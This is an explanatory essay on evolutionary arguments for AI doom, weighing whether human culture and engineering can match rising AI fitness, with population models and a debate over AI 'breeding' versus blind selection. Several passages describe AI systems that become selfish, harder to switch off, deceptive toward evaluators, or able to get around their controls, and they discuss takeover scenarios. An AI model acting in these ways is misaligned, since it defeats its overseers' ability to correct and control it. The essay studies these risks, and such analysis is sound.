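# Evolutionary fitness and AI doom: can humans keep up through culture and engineering, without changing their brains?

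## What fitness means, and how one population displaces another

Evolutionary arguments for AI doom treat humans and AI systems as two competing populations. Doom means that humans die out or permanently lose their say over the future. One such argument, the fitness argument, is that AI systems will eventually displace humans because they keep getting better at spreading, without limit, while human fitness stays at the level set by biology. The culture objection is that humans have long raised their fitness through culture and engineering, with little or no redesign of the brain, and could do so again.

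The best-known version of this worry is Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which argues that competition among companies and militaries will spread AI systems that propagate themselves at human expense. Boudry writes in the forum post *The Selfish Machine* that if slow, carbon-based brains have to compete against silicon-based creatures that are far faster, more intelligent and equally selfish, "then we're toast". Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "fitness" means, and people on both sides use the word loosely.

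### Absolute and relative fitness

Absolute fitness is the factor by which a type or population multiplies in one period. A value of 1 means numbers hold steady, 1.01 means growth of 1%, and anything below 1 means decline. A population that starts with N members and keeps an absolute fitness of W has N × W^t members after t periods. Biologists often take one generation as the period. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) defines absolute fitness as the expected number of surviving offspring an individual produces over a complete life cycle.

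The word "expected" matters because if fitness meant the number of offspring an organism happened to leave, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, comparable to fragility. A fit organism can die young in an accident, just as a fragile glass may never break. Similarly, calling AI systems fitter than humans is informative only if something makes them fitter, such as speed or ease of copying, beyond their growing numbers.

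Relative fitness is one type's absolute fitness divided by that of its competitors. It determines how a type's share of the total changes. If a type's share is p, its share one period later is p × W / W̄, where W is its absolute fitness and W̄ is the average absolute fitness of everything in the total. Relative fitness does not determine the size of the population. Smith and colleagues point out that in models that assign only relative fitness, the population never shrinks, however unfit its members become, because the modeler sets its size separately. They add that relative fitness values from different populations are not comparable. A comparison of humans with AI systems therefore has to start from the absolute fitness of each.

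Comparing fitness also requires a common unit of time. Suppose that humans grow 1% a year with a generation of 25 years, and that an AI lineage grows 50% a year with a new generation every month. Per generation, humans multiply by 1.28 and the AI lineage by only 1.03, so humans look fitter, even though the AI lineage grows far faster per year. Growth per year is the sensible measure when generation times differ this much. It is also a legitimate measure of fitness, because *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* defines absolute fitness as any number that suffices to predict a type's abundance over a short time, and gives the growth rate per head as an example.

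Growth factors multiply from year to year, so a population with variable growth ends up smaller than one that grows steadily with the same average factor. A population that doubles every year quadruples in two years, while one that alternates between a factor of 1 and a factor of 3 only triples, although both average 2. A single year with a factor of zero ends a population, however much it grew before. Long-run fitness therefore depends on surviving shocks as well as on growing quickly between them.

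### Natural selection, with or without genes

Natural selection is the process by which types that multiply faster come to make up more of a population. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. While all three hold, the population changes.

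Lewontin stressed that natural selection requires no particular mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes. It does not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in a broth with more food than both can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the mixture, even while both thrive.

Hendrycks relies on this generality in applying the conditions to AI, and notes that the Price equation, the standard formula for how traits change under selection, contains no genetics. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that comes to this:

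change in the average trait = covariance of relative fitness with the trait + average change from parent to offspring

Suppose half of a population of AI assistants flatter their users (trait value 1) and half do not (0). If the flatterers leave three copies for every one that the others leave, their share rises from 50% to 75%, and the covariance term is 0.25. If developers then retrain the copies so that the average trait value falls by 0.25, the parent-to-offspring term is −0.25 and the average returns to 0.5. In genetic evolution, the parent-to-offspring term comes mostly from small, undirected copying errors. In AI systems and human culture, people deliberately revise what they pass on, so this term can outweigh selection.

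The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports critics' objection that Lewontin's conditions don't specify which individuals belong to one population. This matters for the fitness argument because it combines two separate claims. The first is that selection among AI systems makes them better at spreading, and Lewontin's conditions bear directly on it. The second is that AI systems as a group will outgrow humans and take the resources humans need, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. That could happen without humans and AI systems forming one breeding population, but only if they use some of the same resources.

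Fitness measures how well something spreads, and something can spread well even if it is bad for everyone involved. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because this lets them mate sooner with the mothers. In Harris's model, if deceiving human evaluators earns an AI system more resources than its real ability would, evolution produces deception along with ability. So finding that AI systems are fitter than humans would be no reason to welcome them as successors, and a rise in human fitness would not by itself make human lives better.

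### What counts as reproduction for an AI system

Biologists can measure a bacterial population by counting cells, but it is less obvious what to count for AI systems. The simplest candidate is the running copy, or instance, which an operator creates by loading a model's weights (the numbers set during training) onto more chips. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Instances that share weights and infrastructure can fail together, so 10,000 of them are in one respect less secure than 10,000 animals.

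Another candidate is the derived model. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the result of repeated fine-tuning as a family tree in which every model has exactly one parent and starts from that parent's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. It found that models in the same family resemble one another significantly and that their traits pass down and mutate, so AI models already show both inheritance and variation.

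Inheritance can be even less exact. Developers distill models by training a new one on an old one's outputs, and even when they train from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks counts all of this as retention, because selection needs only some similarity between generations. A lineage, in this broad sense, is a line of AI systems in which later ones inherit weights, code or training methods from earlier ones.

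Humans still do most of the choosing in the differential reproduction of AI systems. Harris defines an AI program's fitness as the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. Lo and Zhao describe lineages that compete for computing resources, capital and attention, and observe that behavior leading to more replication becomes more common even if no AI system intends to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich's paper *The Selfish Machine* likens human selection of AI to domestication, but warns that AI systems that reproduced on their own would be different. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, similarly distinguish "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings, and ask for measurable thresholds between them. Researchers disagree about how close the open settings are. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026),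 in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their warning against the charge that it overstates how close a dangerous regime is, though both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat.

The answer depends on which unit we count. An operator can start ten thousand instances in the morning and shut them all down by evening. A count of published models gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a system with millions of users. Computing resources are probably the best measure for a contest over resources, because they show what a lineage holds. Instances are easier to picture and work well enough for a simple example.

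### Effective human fitness

Effective human fitness, the quantity in dispute, is how well humans persist, grow and hold resources given their tools, knowledge and institutions as well as their bodies. This modestly extends ordinary biological practice. Smith and colleagues include niche construction, the ways organisms alter their surroundings, among the things that determine a population's growth rate. When demographers measure survival in a city with clean water and vaccines, their results include the effects of both, whether or not anyone's genes have changed.

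Humans are distinctive in how much of their learning they pass on. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes each human generation passing a fraction of what it has learned to the next through culture, so death destroys only part of it. The phrase "hold resources" extends fitness beyond a count of births, because a society can have few children and still command more energy and capital every decade.

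### Three ways of losing

People who say that humans would "lose" to AI may mean that the human share of some total falls, that human numbers fall, or that humans lose control over resources and decisions. One of these can happen without the others.

A falling share is the easiest kind of displacement to prove and the least alarming. Harris shows that if one type has a higher long-run growth rate than the rest of the population, its share tends to 1. Harris says the slower type "dies out", meaning only that its share tends to zero. Its numbers may be growing the whole time, like those of the slower bacteria in Lewontin's broth.

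Human numbers fall only if absolute human fitness drops below 1, and extinction follows only if it stays there long enough. A model of this has to track the number of humans as well as their proportion. Lo and Zhao's model does so, with AI behavior affecting human growth and human responses affecting AI growth. In it, the human population can fall to zero, but only under particular conditions, including that AI systems can keep expanding without human help.

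Humans can lose control to AI systems without anyone dying, even while the human population grows. Hendrycks describes companies that hand over one decision after another because AI systems are cheaper and more reliable than staff, and that drop their checks after months without an error. Population size is also a poor guide to control. Chickens outnumber people but have no say in how they live. Likewise, a large population of AI systems might have no control, while a small one might run the power grid.

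### A worked example

Suppose that humans grow 1% a year and AI instances 50% a year, and that AI instances start at a thousandth of human numbers. Each year the ratio of AI instances to humans rises by a factor of 1.5 / 1.01, or about 1.485. The two are equal when that factor, multiplied by itself once a year, reaches 1,000:

t = ln(1,000) / ln(1.5 / 1.01) ≈ 17.5 years

By then the human share has fallen from 99.9% to 50%, although human numbers have risen about 19%. Ten years later the human share is below 2%, although there are 31% more humans than at the start. Starting with fewer AIs gives humans little protection, since an AI population that began at a millionth of human numbers would take only 17.5 years longer to catch up.

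Population shares alone don't show whether the human population is shrinking. Suppose it shrinks by 1% a year while the number of AI instances grows by 47%. Relative fitness is almost exactly the same as before, and the two populations are again equal after about 17.5 years, but by then there are 16% fewer humans than at the start.

In the next case, humans respond. No human population has children fast enough to grow 10% a year, so the faster rates below make sense only as growth in effective human fitness, meaning what humans hold and can do.

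| Human growth per year | Years until AI draws level | Human total by then, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5 | 1.19 times |
| 10% | 22.3 | 8.4 times |
| 40% | 100 | more than 400 trillion times |
| 50% | never | no crossing |

A tenfold increase in the human growth rate delays the crossing by less than five years. Humans would have to match the AI growth rate to prevent the crossing, and any smaller increase only delays it. The delay is long only when the two rates are close, though a delay of a century would matter a great deal to the people who lived during it.

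The 40% row is also unrealistic in the long run, because constant absolute fitness above 1 means endless exponential growth. Smith and colleagues note that no biological population grows this way, because crowding lowers fitness as numbers rise. Humans and AI systems both need energy, land and materials, and each has a carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can support given how that population uses them. If the two used separate resources, each could level off at its own carrying capacity, and human numbers could stay high even if humans were a tiny share of the total. If they use the same resources, AI growth can push absolute human fitness below 1, and then the number of humans falls along with their share.

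## The argument that AI fitness rises while human fitness stays fixed

Versions of the fitness argument are much older than AI, and they differ on what humans stand to lose and why humans can't keep up.

### From steam engines to bacteria

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, appeared four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler compared the lever with the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest ship of the day, and contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants. Machines don't breed, he argued, but people keep and copy the useful ones, so usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals. A footnote adds that human selection works faster than nature, though less surely, and gives the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as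 an example of a vestigial organ in a machine. The knob began as a broad base that kept the heat off the table.

Butler concluded that humans were building their own successors and would lose control to them, but he did not expect human numbers to fall. Humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off than before. Machines would have reason to treat humans kindly, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. His optimism depended on this need, which he thought might end if machines ever developed their own reproductive organs. Lo and Zhao built their model of coexistence around the same question of whether machines will keep needing humans. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and writes that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

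Butler did not explain why humans would fall behind for good, but the roboticist Hans Moravec offered a reason. Moravec (1978) argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that machines evolve through intelligence, language, culture and science, which is so much faster than evolution through DNA that "our biology seems to stand still in comparison". He thought even machines no cleverer than people would have the advantage, because they would cost less to make and maintain, so the same resources would support more of them, and they could work in places where keeping a human alive is very expensive. Most importantly, they could work as engineers on their own design, which would make each generation smarter and cheaper than the last. Moravec saw no reason for these improvements to stop at the human level.

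Moravec expected mixed societies of humans and machines to spread into space, where people, unlike machines, need pressurized habitats. Communities with fewer people per machine would therefore expand faster and come to make up most of the intelligent activity in the solar system, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. Humans would be displaced only in the sense that their share would fall. Moravec thought this would happen however benevolent the machines were, and was fairly cheerful about it because human culture would live on in them.

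For people who wanted to keep up in person, Moravec considered two routes. He dismissed genetic engineering as "building robots out of proteins", which tolerate only a narrow range of temperatures. The other was to replace the brain with a computer program, one small clump of neurons at a time, and then run the program a thousand times faster. So he took it for granted that only a different kind of brain could change human fitness, which he said outright was as good as fixed. He was badly wrong to suppose that machines able to think as well as humans might begin to appear within ten years, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

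In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec called the process a genetic takeover. Culture, which so far has needed human bodies to carry it, would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". This is a problem for the culture objection, which counts culture as a human asset, because Moravec expected humans to carry culture only temporarily.

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, was more hopeful about life on Earth. Only humans would be able to vote there, and they would vote to tax the robot industries for their own support and to build laws into the robots' control systems. People could improve their bodies and minds within "broad human bounds", but anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave the planet. Human fitness on Earth would therefore be limited partly by the voters' own choice, and the same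 legal order would protect them from the consequences. That protection would not extend to space, where an entity that fell behind its neighbors would probably "be eaten", with its materials and energy put to someone else's use. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who waited too long to transform themselves.

Moravec's later book *Robot* explains how humans could lose to robots without being attacked. The computer scientist Bill Joy quotes the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). According to Moravec, when a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all of South America's marsupials. He argued that robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would incidentally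 drive prices beyond what humans could afford. The comparison is loose, because opossums are marsupials and still thrive in South America, and because humans, unlike marsupials, have governments that can collect taxes. Moravec more or less granted the second point, writing that governments could use taxes to keep humans in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin came closest to answering the culture objection in advance. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that self-reproducing artificial organisms would emerge within fifty to a hundred years because people could make money from them. They expected these organisms to evolve in a Lamarckian way, passing on what they acquired during their lives, as Lamarck wrongly believed giraffes do when they stretch their necks. Human culture does evolve this way, and Farmer and Belin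 credit it with taking people from the first languages to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years.

Farmer and Belin then argue that culture can develop only so far without biological change, because a human brain can absorb only a limited part of what its culture produces. People already leave the excess to computers. Artificial organisms could redesign themselves along with their culture, so they would not face this limit. Farmer and Belin did not think humans had to face it forever either. They expected many parents to volunteer once genetic engineers could reliably raise children's intelligence, and they thought the resulting people might differ a good deal from today's. Their claim is therefore about humans with present-day brains. They assert it without estimating how much more culture such brains could support, and the dispute over the culture objection depends largely on that amount.

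*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how minds that are not limited by biology could still be outcompeted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined uploads, which are human minds copied from brains onto computers. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy needs no childhood, so a population of uploads might double within days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until it barely supported further copying. In one scenario, uploads compete by outsourcing parts of their own minds. They buy arithmetic from a specialist module, then language, and finally decisions about their personal lives. More efficient rivals gradually outcompete uploads that prefer to do these things themselves. In another scenario, the fittest way of life is endless repetitive work.

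Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and keep up interests such as friendship, art and play. Eudaemonic uploads run on the same hardware as their rivals and copy themselves just as fast, but they fall behind because they refuse to give up consciousness or these interests. Likewise, even if engineers removed every limit of the human body, human fitness could still be limited because people might decline the changes that would make them competitive. Bostrom presents all this as a possibility, and writes that there is no strong reason for or against assuming that future selection will favor such outcomes.

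The AI researcher Beren Millidge restated the argument in April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4. Millidge wrote that AI lets capital buy intellectual work directly, much as the industrial revolution let it buy motion, and expected this to make human labor economically worthless. AI systems can clone themselves using almost no resources and share skills by exchanging code, and huge populations of them might run on little energy. Millidge therefore suggested thinking of them as bacteria, which multiply to fill every available niche, pass pieces of DNA to one another and adapt very quickly.

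Millidge thought that humans who owned some of the original capital might live off it for a long time while the machine economy boomed. But they would need their property rights to hold forever among entities that were far smarter than them and competing at the edge of subsistence, which Millidge thought extremely unlikely.

The essay claims that evolution works against humans even if alignment succeeds, where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. An aligned system spends some of its effort on humans, which puts it at a disadvantage against selfish rivals. A few dominant companies can sustain that disadvantage, but companies under full competition can't, so selection would remove alignment from later generations of AI. Millidge sees alignment as useful chiefly because it makes it safe to keep AI in few hands, which keeps selection weak.

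Millidge acknowledged that AI systems did not yet copy themselves. The comparison with bacteria has another weakness, because humans have survived even though bacteria have always outnumbered and outbred them. One reason is that people and bacteria mostly live on different resources.

### The premises

Put together from these texts, the fitness argument has five premises:

1. AI systems come under natural selection.
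2. The fitness of AI systems rises without bound.
3. Human fitness is fixed.
4. Humans and AI systems need the same resources.
5. Nothing outside the competition, such as a government or a system of property rights, protects the loser.

If all five premises hold, AI systems eventually take the resources that humans live on. No single text contains all five. Moravec comes closest, but his works span two decades, and he expected human voters to keep the fifth from holding on Earth. Butler would have rejected the fourth, because he thought the interests of humans and machines were inseparable. These writers disagree most about the third.

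| Author | What keeps humans behind | Is the fixed-human premise stated? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Living things progress slowly | Implied | Destroy the machines |
| Moravec | Biology evolves too slowly to matter | Stated | Move the mind to a computer |
| Farmer and Belin | The brain can absorb only so much culture | Stated, for unmodified brains | Genetic engineering |
| Bostrom | People keep pursuits that don't pay | Implied | A world order that changes what selection rewards |
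| Millidge | Humans are badly placed to compete with minds that can be copied | Implied | Keep AI in few hands until humans merge with it |

When Moravec states the premise that human fitness stays fixed, he means that it rises too slowly to count. Farmer and Belin mean that it has a ceiling. The argument still works with this weaker claim, because if AI fitness really rises without bound, it will pass any ceiling on human fitness. Supporters of the culture objection therefore have to show more than that humans can improve. They have to show either that humans can keep improving at a comparable pace or that AI fitness also has a ceiling, in which case a limited human improvement might be enough.

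Engineers could raise the fitness of AI systems by design, without selection among variants, and humans would be in the same trouble if the later premises held. The premise about selection adds a reason to doubt that good intentions will last, since less considerate systems may spread faster than those built by a careful company.

The last premise is probably the hardest to establish, because a single reliable protector would make it false. Bostrom gives some grounds for it. Powerful agents might steal from weaker ones or persuade governments to pass laws in their favor. Even property rights that everyone respected would cover only what people already own, and most of the resources in space have no owner yet. These are reasons to expect protection to be imperfect over a very long period, but they don't show that it would fail within a few generations. Moravec, who firmly believed in eventual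 succession, thought that taxes and votes could work for quite a while.

### Doom without selection

Many arguments for AI doom don't depend on evolutionary selection. In the most familiar one, a single AI system with the wrong goals becomes capable enough to outwit its makers and seizes power before anyone can stop it. Bostrom distinguishes this scenario, in which a self-improving AI with badly designed goals could end the human world suddenly, from evolutionary scenarios, in which it would end gradually.

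A single AI system could seize power without offspring or rivals, whether or not human fitness is fixed. A society that had just doubled its wealth and cured its worst diseases could still lose everything to such a system. The culture objection is therefore a reply to the fitness argument, but it gives little reassurance about such a takeover.

The two arguments also imply different remedies. If the danger is one misaligned system, aligning that system removes it. Under the fitness argument, aligning the first systems only postpones the problem unless something prevents their less scrupulous descendants from spreading. Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent that spread in the long run. Millidge's ideal is similar, a single AI system aligned with humans.

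For someone who mainly fears an AI takeover, keeping AI in few hands is risky because a single failure could be decisive. Having many competing AI systems gives some protection against any one of them going wrong, but it also creates the variation and competition that selection acts on. People who take both takeover and selection seriously have to decide which is the worse danger before they can say whether AI should be in few hands or many.

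Some accounts combine elements of the two. In Hendrycks's argument, competition among developers produces the selfish systems that might later seize power. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence to many AI systems without any seizure of power.

### A model of two competitors

Ecologists have a standard model of two populations that compete for resources, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Applied to humans and AI systems, it consists of two equations:

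dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + a × A) / K_H)

dA/dt = r_A × A × (1 − (A + b × H) / K_A)

The symbols have these meanings:

- H and A are the numbers of humans and AI instances, here in billions.
- dH/dt and dA/dt are the rates at which those numbers change, per year.
- r_H and r_A are the growth rates per head when there is no crowding at all.
- K_H and K_A are the carrying capacities of humans and AI systems, each without the other.
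- a is the effect of one AI instance on human growth, compared with the effect of one additional human.
- b is the effect of one human on AI growth, compared with the effect of one additional AI instance.

The part in parentheses measures how much room is left. When H is tiny and there are no AI systems, it is close to 1 and the human population grows at its full rate. When H + a × A reaches K_H, it is zero and growth stops. Above K_H, it is negative and the population shrinks. If a is 0.5, two AI instances use up as much of what humans need as one more human would.

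To find out whether humans survive, suppose that AI systems have filled their capacity and only a few humans are left. H is then close to zero and A equals K_A, so the human growth rate per head is r_H × (1 − a × K_A / K_H). This is positive only if

K_H > a × K_A

The right-hand side is the pressure that a full-sized AI population puts on human resources, expressed as a number of people. If human capacity exceeds it, the few remaining humans multiply. If it doesn't, they dwindle to nothing. When both populations survive, each stops changing once its own parentheses equal zero. Solving the two conditions together gives the number of humans:

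H = (K_H − a × K_A) / (1 − a × b)

In the four cases below, b is always 0.5.

| Human capacity K_H | AI capacity K_A | AI's effect on humans, a | Pressure a × K_A | Humans in the end | AI instances in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 5.9 | 47.1 |

With a capacity of 10 billion, humans die out, because AI systems put as much pressure on their resources as 15 billion extra people would. Doubling human capacity to 20 billion lets humans survive. The culture objection relies on this kind of change, since better farming or cheaper energy can raise the number of people the planet supports without changing anyone's brain. But the population settles at about 6.7 billion, fewer than the original capacity would have supported without AI.

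It is also temporary if AI systems keep improving. When their capacity rises from 30 to 50 billion, the pressure rises to 25 and humans die out after all. Reducing AI's effect on humans from 0.5 to 0.3 brings the pressure back to 15, and about 5.9 billion people survive. People might achieve this reduction, for instance, by powering data centers from sources they don't need themselves or by reserving farmland for food.

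The growth rates r_H and r_A determine which population pulls ahead while both have room to expand, but they appear in neither the survival condition nor the final numbers. An AI population that grows 1,000% a year ends up at the same level as one that grows 1% a year, only sooner. A higher human growth rate doesn't help either. In the first case, once AI systems have filled their capacity and humans are few, the human population shrinks by half of r_H each year, so humans disappear faster if their growth rate is higher. The decline is 0.5% a year if r_H is 1%, and 5% a year if r_H is 10%.

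The one exception is when a full-sized human population could also keep a small AI population from growing. The outcome would then depend on which side established itself first, and a higher growth rate could be decisive. This requires b × K_H to be greater than K_A. In the four cases, b × K_H is at most 10 and K_A is at least 30, so a small AI population always grows.

Under the model's survival condition, an unbounded rise in AI fitness threatens humans only if it raises the pressure a × K_A, and faster copying alone is not enough. With K_H at 20 and a at 0.5, humans die out once AI capacity exceeds 40. Cutting a to 0.3 raises that limit to about 67, but AI capacity would exceed that too if it kept growing. If K_A keeps rising and a stays the same, humans survive only as long as K_H rises in proportion.

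More AI instances don't necessarily increase the pressure on humans. Suppose engineers halve the energy each instance uses. The same power stations then support twice as many instances, so K_A doubles, but each instance takes half as much from humans, so a halves. Their product is unchanged, and humans are no worse off. Millidge's point that AI could run on far less energy therefore doesn't by itself show that humans lose. In the third case, the extra instances harm humans because each one takes as much as before.

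The model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions favor the fitness argument. Because a is positive, every AI instance harms humans. But an AI system that designed better crops would raise K_H, and Bostrom notes that even robots of no value in themselves could be good for humans on balance if they increased the total supply of resources. The AI population in the equations can also grow with no humans left, which assumes that machines can already reproduce without human help, an ability Butler was still waiting for them to develop.

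The populations in the model also don't make deals. Bostrom doubts that competitive exclusion applies to intelligent agents, because they can form alliances. Advanced agents might even be able to make permanent commitments and prove to others that they are bound by them. A weaker party that joined the winning coalition early could then be permanently safe.

Other omissions make the outlook for humans too optimistic. The equations don't include wars or epidemics, so a very small population can recover from any low point, whereas a real one might die out in a bad decade. They also leave out who is in control, so the 5.9 billion survivors in the last case could be free citizens, or they could be kept and well cared for, like the horses in Butler's comparison.

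Finally, the equations treat both capacities, K_A and K_H, as constants, so the model does not predict how they change over time. The second and third premises of the fitness argument are claims about those changes.

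## Whether AI fitness rises, and whether it has a ceiling

The first two premises of the fitness argument are that AI systems come under natural selection and that their fitness rises without bound. Both are about AI alone, and either could be true without the other. AI systems could come under selection without getting steadily fitter, or they could get fitter only because engineers keep improving them. Much of the published dispute is about a further claim, that the fittest AI systems will be selfish.

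### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. The first claim rests on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, and because a group of different models usually makes better decisions than one model. Later systems will resemble earlier ones because developers reuse what worked. Some will spread faster than others because people buy and imitate successful products. Hendrycks's example from ordinary software is Internet Explorer, which lost its users to browsers such as Chrome despite Microsoft's monopoly. Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

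Here, a system is "selfish" if it does things that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does seeming useful, since trainers who can't tell a true answer from a pleasing one will reward both. A system that a company has built into its daily operations is harder to switch off than one it hardly uses, so it tends to last longer. Weak constraints can also be an advantage, because an agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught, and will sometimes earn less for its owner. Selfish systems can spread in these ways even if nobody wants them to be selfish, because owners want profit and their rivals have to copy whatever earns it.

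Hendrycks cites the history of AI as support. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and large language models gained abilities their developers had not predicted. At each step, performance improved and human understanding declined. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that they select for selfishness.

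Hendrycks also compares the fitness of AI and humans. If an AI system thought a million times faster than a person, it could do 11 days of human thinking in a second. Humans need nine months and then about 20 years to produce a working adult, whereas an AI system could copy itself "perfectly without limit". Most of this comparison is about ability, which only partly determines fitness. Chess programs, for example, have been better than any human for decades, but they spread only when people choose to install them.

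### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from mating, so selection has made many breeds meek and obedient.

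Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense, which includes breeding, makes it easy to show that AI systems are under selection. But the conclusion that they will become selfish requires a narrower sense, in which no one is choosing. By their account, Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it greatly affects which traits result.

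They also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scheme, which rates how Darwinian an evolutionary process is along several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, variation consists of small random changes, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and nobody plans the outcome. Engineers, by contrast, redesign AI systems in large, deliberate steps and borrow freely from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, they choose with some foresight which systems to release.

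Hendrycks would answer that competition leaves AI companies no choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would lower its safety standards.

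Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from both. Regulators can list the main ways in which a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for millennia without knowing anything about genes. But they add that the potatoes those breeders produced were often poisonous, so their answer is only partly reassuring.

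Domestication here means only that humans control reproduction, so a domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army that selects AI systems for lethality is domesticating them, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. The argument shows that selection does not always make AI systems selfish, but the outcome still depends on what the people doing the selecting want and what they can notice.

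The weaker point is what breeders can notice. Hendrycks anticipated that a system might work out how humans were selecting it and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich call this nearly circular, because a system that hides selfish motives must already have them. But a model can learn to give pleasing but false answers without any prior motive, if evaluators keep rewarding those answers. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that this would only look like deception, because a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be right for a single conversation, but it is less convincing for a line of products, because developers are more likely to build on a model that impressed its users.

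### When breeders lose control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete for computing time and money, blind selection could make them selfish and hard to switch off. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, which then would not be blind even without human breeders.

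Whether selection is blind matters little to the fitness argument. AI systems that planned their own improvement would put the same pressure on human resources as systems that improved without planning. The systems don't have to be selfish, either. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cattle are docile, and breeding has made them one of the most successful large animals on Earth, partly at the expense of wild animals that needed the same land. Obedient AI systems could likewise take up more and more land and power on their owners' behalf. The owners might do well, like the farmers, while people who owned no AI systems would be more like the wild animals.

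Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), warn that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They regard evolving AI as a possible new major transition in evolution, one of the rare steps that change how life is organized. Szathmáry helped develop the theory of these transitions. The distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" settings comes from their paper.

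In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections to comparing AI systems with domestic animals. One objection is that farmers select for traits such as fur color and milk, which don't affect farmers' control over the animals, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which is what lets humans stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance has to be programmed or has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard. Software agents that write code and use other computers have many more opportunities to get around their controls, so the record of chess programs is weak evidence about them.

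Müller and colleagues also object that control over AI is scattered. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so even if its developer selected for docility, later users may select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred their animals without central direction, and that breeders who want different things are less likely to produce one dominant type. An AI system that a criminal breeds for harm is still a product of human intentions, but it can hurt people anyway, so safety depends on the worst breeders as well as the best.

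In July 2026, Müller and colleagues, drawing on Hendrycks, restated another objection. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their visible behavior, and behavioral tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and "not without risk", but replies that animal breeders have always worked this way. However, an AI developer who overlooks a dangerous trait may release it in millions of copies at once, rather than in a single litter.

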